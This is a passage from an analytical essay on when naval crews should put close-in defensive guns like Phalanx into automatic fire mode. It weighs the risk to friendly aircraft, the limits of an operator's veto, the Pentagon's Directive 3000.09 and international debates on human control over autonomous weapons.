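Suppose one friendly pass in 20 is fast enough to meet the speed condition, and 99% of those aircraft answer IFF. The rule then exposes at most one pass in 2,000 to automatic fire. In the earlier Gulf example, automatic was the better choice if mistaken fire was rarer than 1 in 720, so this rule would be good enough. If the ship's IFF equipment fails, as many as one pass in 20 could be exposed, which would be far too dangerous. In that case, the crew should let the system recommend fire but not order it, at least while friendly jets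 are flying.

### Checking that the target is real

Radar can mistake stray echoes for an aircraft or missile. Thomas and colleagues explain that the Ship Self-Defense System scores each new track by how rarely such a false one should appear:

score = log₁₀(1 / expected false tracks per hour)

A score of 5 means one false track in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The crew's rules set a minimum score for automatic fire. The designers wanted the average time between false engagements to be much longer than the system's working life.

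The score rises as the radars detect the target again and falls when they miss it. A new detection counts for less when there are many stray echoes nearby, because one of them could have landed where the system expected the target. The chance of that is:

1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

A is the area where the system predicts the target will be, G is the area of the whole region, and N is the number of contacts in that region on each radar sweep. If A is a thousandth of G, the chance is about 1% with 10 contacts and nearly 10% with 100. Near a cluttered coast, the system may therefore need more detections and fire later. It can save time by using a fire-control radar to confirm the target.

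This check prevents the ship from shooting at nothing, but it does not protect friendly aircraft. A friendly jet is a real object and may give a clearer radar track than a small missile.

### What the tests have covered

In June 1993 engineers tested an early version of the Ship Self-Defense System on the landing ship USS Whidbey Island. Norcutt reports that it automatically engaged two targets, a towed decoy and a jet drone, at nearly the same time, using Phalanx and a short-range missile. Prengaman and colleagues call the result a "doctrine-controlled combat system", meaning that written rules governed when it fired.

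The demonstration is good evidence that the gun can work under such rules, but weak evidence that the rules protect friends, because the ship was meant to shoot both targets. The engineers also wrote the software to integrate IFF equipment only after the demonstration, for the production version, which passed the Navy's formal operational tests in 1997.

Later testing has been incomplete. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*, a report on fiscal year 2024 by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), found that the Navy had neither carried out nor scheduled eight of nine planned tests of the version for older landing ships. The Navy had also postponed a test of how well the system works with other ships, which matters for shared tracks. The report contains no finding about how often the system might engage a friendly aircraft.

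### Changes after Gettysburg and the drone attacks

The clearest changes since the Gettysburg shootdown are to IFF and training. Navy officials told The War Zone in December 2025 that they were correcting the IFF software across the fleet and had started 15 training initiatives. The software fixes were prompted by mistaken missile launches, but better identification should also help a close-in gun that takes its targets from the ship's combat system.

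DOT&E reports that a new version of the Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, Baseline 12, also makes major changes to the engagement rules and to how the system assigns weapons. Its stated purpose is to help ships survive, and the Navy planned to begin operational tests in fiscal year 2027. The Navy has not announced a general change to the close-in gun's mode in response to drones.

Drones make speed less useful for telling enemies from friends. A drone at 50 metres per second is only slightly faster than the helicopter in the example, and slower than many helicopters in normal flight. If the crew lowers the minimum speed enough to fire on drones automatically, the ship's own helicopters will depend almost entirely on IFF for protection. Against one slow drone, it is safer to leave the minimum speed high and let an operator with a camera decide whether to fire. If many drones arrive together,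 the operator may not have time to check each one, and the crew may have to keep its helicopters away so that the gun can fire automatically.

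## What does the choice show about delegating force to fast machines?

When a weapon has to act within seconds, the most important human judgment comes earlier, when someone chooses its mode, the conditions for firing and the area it covers. An officer who switches a close-in gun to automatic off a hostile coast has made the main decision before any missile appears. This is a good argument for automatic fire in some conditions, but it works only if the officer knows roughly what the gun could hit, so it is a poor argument for automatic weapons in general.

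### Judgment before the shot

American policy rests on the same idea. To meet the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate without manual control (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

American diplomats said at UN talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). That fairly describes manual mode against a supersonic missile, when the operator has about two seconds to respond.

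Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in how it performs. A crew that selects automatic gives up some direct control and relies more on the people who designed and tested the gun. So a navy that wants its crews to use the mode more often needs better evidence of how the gun responds to friendly aircraft than is now public.

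Someone also has to make the early decision deliberately, because a watch can inherit a mode from the previous watch without anyone judging whether it still suits the situation. Stark's gun was in standby because nobody had thought about it that evening, and Hanit's captain reportedly didn't know the state of his own defenses.

### Can anyone decide to attack a target they have not foreseen?

Suppose a captain switches a gun to automatic at noon, and at three o'clock it shoots down a friendly jet the captain knew nothing about. It would be odd to say the captain decided to attack that jet, so perhaps a person has died without anyone deciding to use force against them.

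Two standards in the literature give this worry some support. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility, including being able to reasonably foresee the consequences of a decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, requires that the people who verify targets and start using lethal force have enough time to deliberate. Nobody verifies the individual target in automatic mode, so this mode can meet Asaro's standard only if deliberating about a kind of target is enough.

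Deciding on a kind of target in advance is often enough. Commanders regularly give orders about kinds of targets, such as any vehicle that drives through a barrier, and remain responsible for what their soldiers do under those orders. The captain in the example chose to accept a risk to whatever flew past, without deciding to attack the jet itself. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much the captain could have known about that afternoon's flights.

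The risk to friendly aircraft is much easier to judge when the gun is on automatic for a limited time. Suppose two friendly aircraft an hour come within its range. If a captain selects automatic for ten minutes after a warning, the average number exposed is a third, and the captain can ask the carrier whether one is due. Over an eight-hour watch, 16 aircraft would be exposed on average, and the flight schedule will probably change before the watch ends.

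Limits on area matter even more. A gun that opens fire at 3.7 km covers about 43 square kilometres, while a weapon that reaches 70 km covers about 15,400, roughly 360 times as much. No captain can keep track of everything flying in that space.

The burst that hit USS Missouri is a harder case. Nobody on USS Jarrett chose the chaff cloud as a target. But ships under missile attack launch chaff, so the crew could have foreseen that the gun might fire at chaff, if not at that particular cloud. If the cause was a malfunction, as the Pentagon said, the crew had less chance to foresee it, and more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed, tested or maintained the gun.

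### Is the operator's veto real?

When the gun is in automatic, an operator's override is useful only if it comes after the gun ranks a contact, at about 10,000 yards, and before the first burst, at about 4,000 yards. The operator has 8 to 18 seconds if the contact is a missile, depending on its speed, and about 24 seconds if it is a friendly jet flying at 230 metres per second.

The last figure matters most, because the operator needs the veto when the contact is a friend. Twenty-four seconds is plenty for an operator who already knows that a jet is due on that bearing, but if the operator has to ask, a typical 15-second decision leaves only nine seconds to notice the contact, ask the question and use the override.

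The cost of inattention also depends on the mode. A distracted operator may lose the ship in manual, or a friendly aircraft in automatic.

The Patriot missile's friendly-fire deaths in 2003 show that a crew's veto may be worth little even when the crew has more time to use it. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no friendly IFF reply. The crew could have held fire, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

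John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of these accidents at the Army's request. Drawing on that work and his long experience with Patriot, he concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had turned the system's operators into supervisors, but the Army had not changed their training to match. Crews practiced routine drills and learned too little about when the system might be wrong. Hawley argued that people are poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, so a person at the console is not much of a safeguard by itself.

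Hawley's conclusions come from an expert's study of one system and a few accidents, so they can't show how often a well-trained crew would catch a mistake. But they fit what happened to the Tornado, and they apply more strongly to a close-in gun, whose operator has less time.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts used public material to compare 28 air defense systems and examined accidents including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. They found that, as militaries automated more of the work, many operators were left with only a minimal role in particular targeting decisions. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and have a real chance to question its assessment.

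A gun operator can learn the first of these in training. The second depends mostly on what other people in the combat information center pass on, and the third on the speed of the target.

Both studies rely on accidents, which are a biased sample because crews who correctly overrode a machine, or correctly let it fire, rarely attract an inquiry. The Vincennes case also shows human error, since the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing and the crew got this wrong. The studies give strong evidence that a human veto can become meaningless in practice, but little evidence of how often this happens.

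Better training could help with part of the problem. Devitt accepts that people can practice simple rules until they apply them quickly, but argues that nobody can speed up careful reflection in the same way. A crew can drill an operator to override the gun whenever a contact appears on the bearing of a returning helicopter. But working out whether an unexpected jet is friendly takes careful reflection, and practice will not enable an operator to do it in nine seconds.

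So the veto works when the operator is watching, knows which friendly units are due and may use the override without asking permission. On a watch as thinly staffed as Stark's, the operator would have had a formal veto but little chance of using it.

### The American rule for defensive weapons

The Pentagon first issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. According to FAS, the stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

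The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A Phalanx in automatic fits the definition, while the same gun in manual is closer to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. The categories are easy to confuse because one switch moves a gun between them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely do confuse them.

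All such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." They must also finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or prompt for further input. Their controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. This last requirement is very relevant to the close-in gun because people easily confuse standby with manual.

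New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the services field them. The directive exempts a weapon from this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people.
- It provides local defense against attacks that are urgent or that arrive in overwhelming numbers.
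- It protects a base with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

An automatic close-in gun fits this description almost perfectly, but the exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests, and its users must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

The exemption may matter less than it appears. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need.

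The exemption has also grown to cover cases further from a crew defending its own ship. The 2012 version covered defenses on crewed platforms and at crewed bases. The 2023 version adds networked defense, in which the weapon may be away from the base it protects, and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle before. No new text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

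Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has already raised friendly fire in the debate over the revision. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, he first asked how the new directive would stop these weapons and AI targeting tools from hitting American troops. He also asked about enemies who might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. A weapon that classifies contacts only by their motion seems vulnerable to this, because an enemy can copy a motion.

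A Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the reports covered close-in guns and included near misses, they could supply the missing evidence on how often these guns endanger friends. The bill also calls for human judgment but does not specify what that would involve.

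### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons. According to Devitt's summary of its 2021 position, people must be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and deactivate them, and governments should ban those that target people. The committee also recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, location and scale of use.

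A close-in gun can meet most of these limits if the crew uses automatic mode for short periods away from friendly forces. Timely intervention is harder to meet if it requires an operator to be able to stop any given burst, because fast targets don't leave enough time. The gun can meet this limit if the crew only has to switch it out of automatic before friendly aircraft arrive. That reading is more sensible for missile defense, but it depends heavily on the crew knowing about those aircraft in time.

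Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and for most of that time could not agree on what the term meant. Britain's 2017 definition covered only systems able to understand "higher-level intent", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. An automatic Phalanx, which the Royal Navy also uses, would not have met that definition. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that the definition served a political aim. Britain has since softened it. China supported a ban in 2018, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes China's criteria for what to ban as implausible.

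In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reported that international talks had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that the UN's group of government experts has since settled on one, which covers weapons able to find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, when no operator steps in.

Lundgren and Wood object that this definition is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people even if the weapon attacks only objects. The close-in gun's record supports them, since the gun is purely defensive and yet wreckage from a target drone killed a civilian on USS Antrim. But governments could adopt the broad definition, count the gun as an autonomous weapon, and still permit it under conditions.

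The experts used to describe the human role as "meaningful human control", but Hepworth and colleagues report that they now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is closer to the American wording but keeps the word "control". It suits the naval case, since the right amount of control over a close-in gun varies with who is nearby. It is also vague enough for governments that disagree about automatic fire to accept.

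### Deciding in advance, on paper

Some writers want to make the early decision more formal. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Before using an autonomous weapon, commanders would work through what it might do and write down which actions they authorize. Investigators could check that document after an accident.

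Captains already write battle orders, and some ships' combat systems use written rules for automatic fire. Devitt's main addition is a preparation step for very fast systems, in which people would watch simulations slowed down enough for them to consider each decision. At a tenth of normal speed, the 18 seconds a subsonic missile takes to fly from 10,000 to 4,000 yards would last three minutes. A captain could stop the simulation, add a returning helicopter, see whether the gun would fire on it, and change the rules before signing them.

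The medical comparison is weaker than the proposal itself. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a captain's directive endangers pilots who never agreed to it. Having the commander of the carrier's aircraft help write the directive would partly remedy this. Another difference is that a doctor can interpret a patient's wishes in a situation the patient did not imagine, while the gun applies its criteria exactly as they stand.

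Devitt admits that the chapter offers a method but does not settle the legal or ethical requirements. It also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract. A gun with fixed criteria probably is. The bigger danger on a ship is that the contract goes out of date, as happened with USS Gettysburg's information about which jets had landed.

Hepworth and colleagues would go further and replace the goal of human control with human command. They argue that "control" assumes fairly simple machines and constant supervision. Under the kind of command they favor, leaders state their intent, set the acceptable risk and trust subordinates to work out the details. But they are unsure how far machines can meet several of the principles this involves.

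Comparing a close-in gun to a subordinate soon becomes misleading, because the gun cannot infer the limits of an order. A sailor told to protect the ship knows without further orders not to shoot down its own helicopter. With the gun, someone has to turn the captain's intent into a minimum speed, a blocked sector or a change of mode. The word "command" describes the captain's responsibility well, but it makes setting up the gun sound easier than it is.

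### Where the naval case stops being a guide

People often cite automatic missile defense as a precedent because it has existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood point out that these systems already count as autonomous weapons under the most widely used definition, so the category is not new. Bode and Watts draw a more worrying lesson from the same history, that governments have got used to very limited human control without ever openly deciding it was acceptable.

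The gun is one of the easiest cases to defend, for reasons that many other weapons lack.

| Feature | Why it helps on a ship | A use that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | The crew can find out which friends are within about 4 km | Long-range air defense, such as Patriot |
| Few target types | Little at sea flies toward a ship at missile speed | A drone searching for vehicles in a town |
| Crew on board | The people it protects can watch it and override it | An uncrewed vessel, or a weapon defending a distant base |
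| A mode the crew can switch off | The crew can leave automatic before a helicopter lands | A weapon that has lost contact with its operators |
| Fixed criteria | Engineers can test how it will respond | A system that keeps learning after the military fields it |

Besides supervising the guns, the crew affects how much risk to friendly pilots is justified. In the Gulf example, switching to automatic was worth some risk to those pilots because a hit on the ship would kill 37 people. A hit on an uncrewed vessel would kill no one aboard, so the value of the vessel or of whatever it protects would have to justify the same risk. The 2023 directive nevertheless exempts the defense of both crewed and uncrewed vessels from senior review.

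Speed alone is also a weak reason to hand a decision to a machine. A close-in gun has to fire quickly because a missile is about to hit the ship. A military that attacks faster than people can think has usually chosen that pace, and may be able to slow down if it accepts some disadvantage. Automatic fire is easier to justify when the enemy sets the deadline and waiting means being hit.

The gun itself loses some of these advantages when a crew uses it against slow drones and small boats. These targets resemble friendly or civilian traffic far more than a missile does, and the boats usually carry people. A captain who selects automatic against them is much less sure what the gun may hit.
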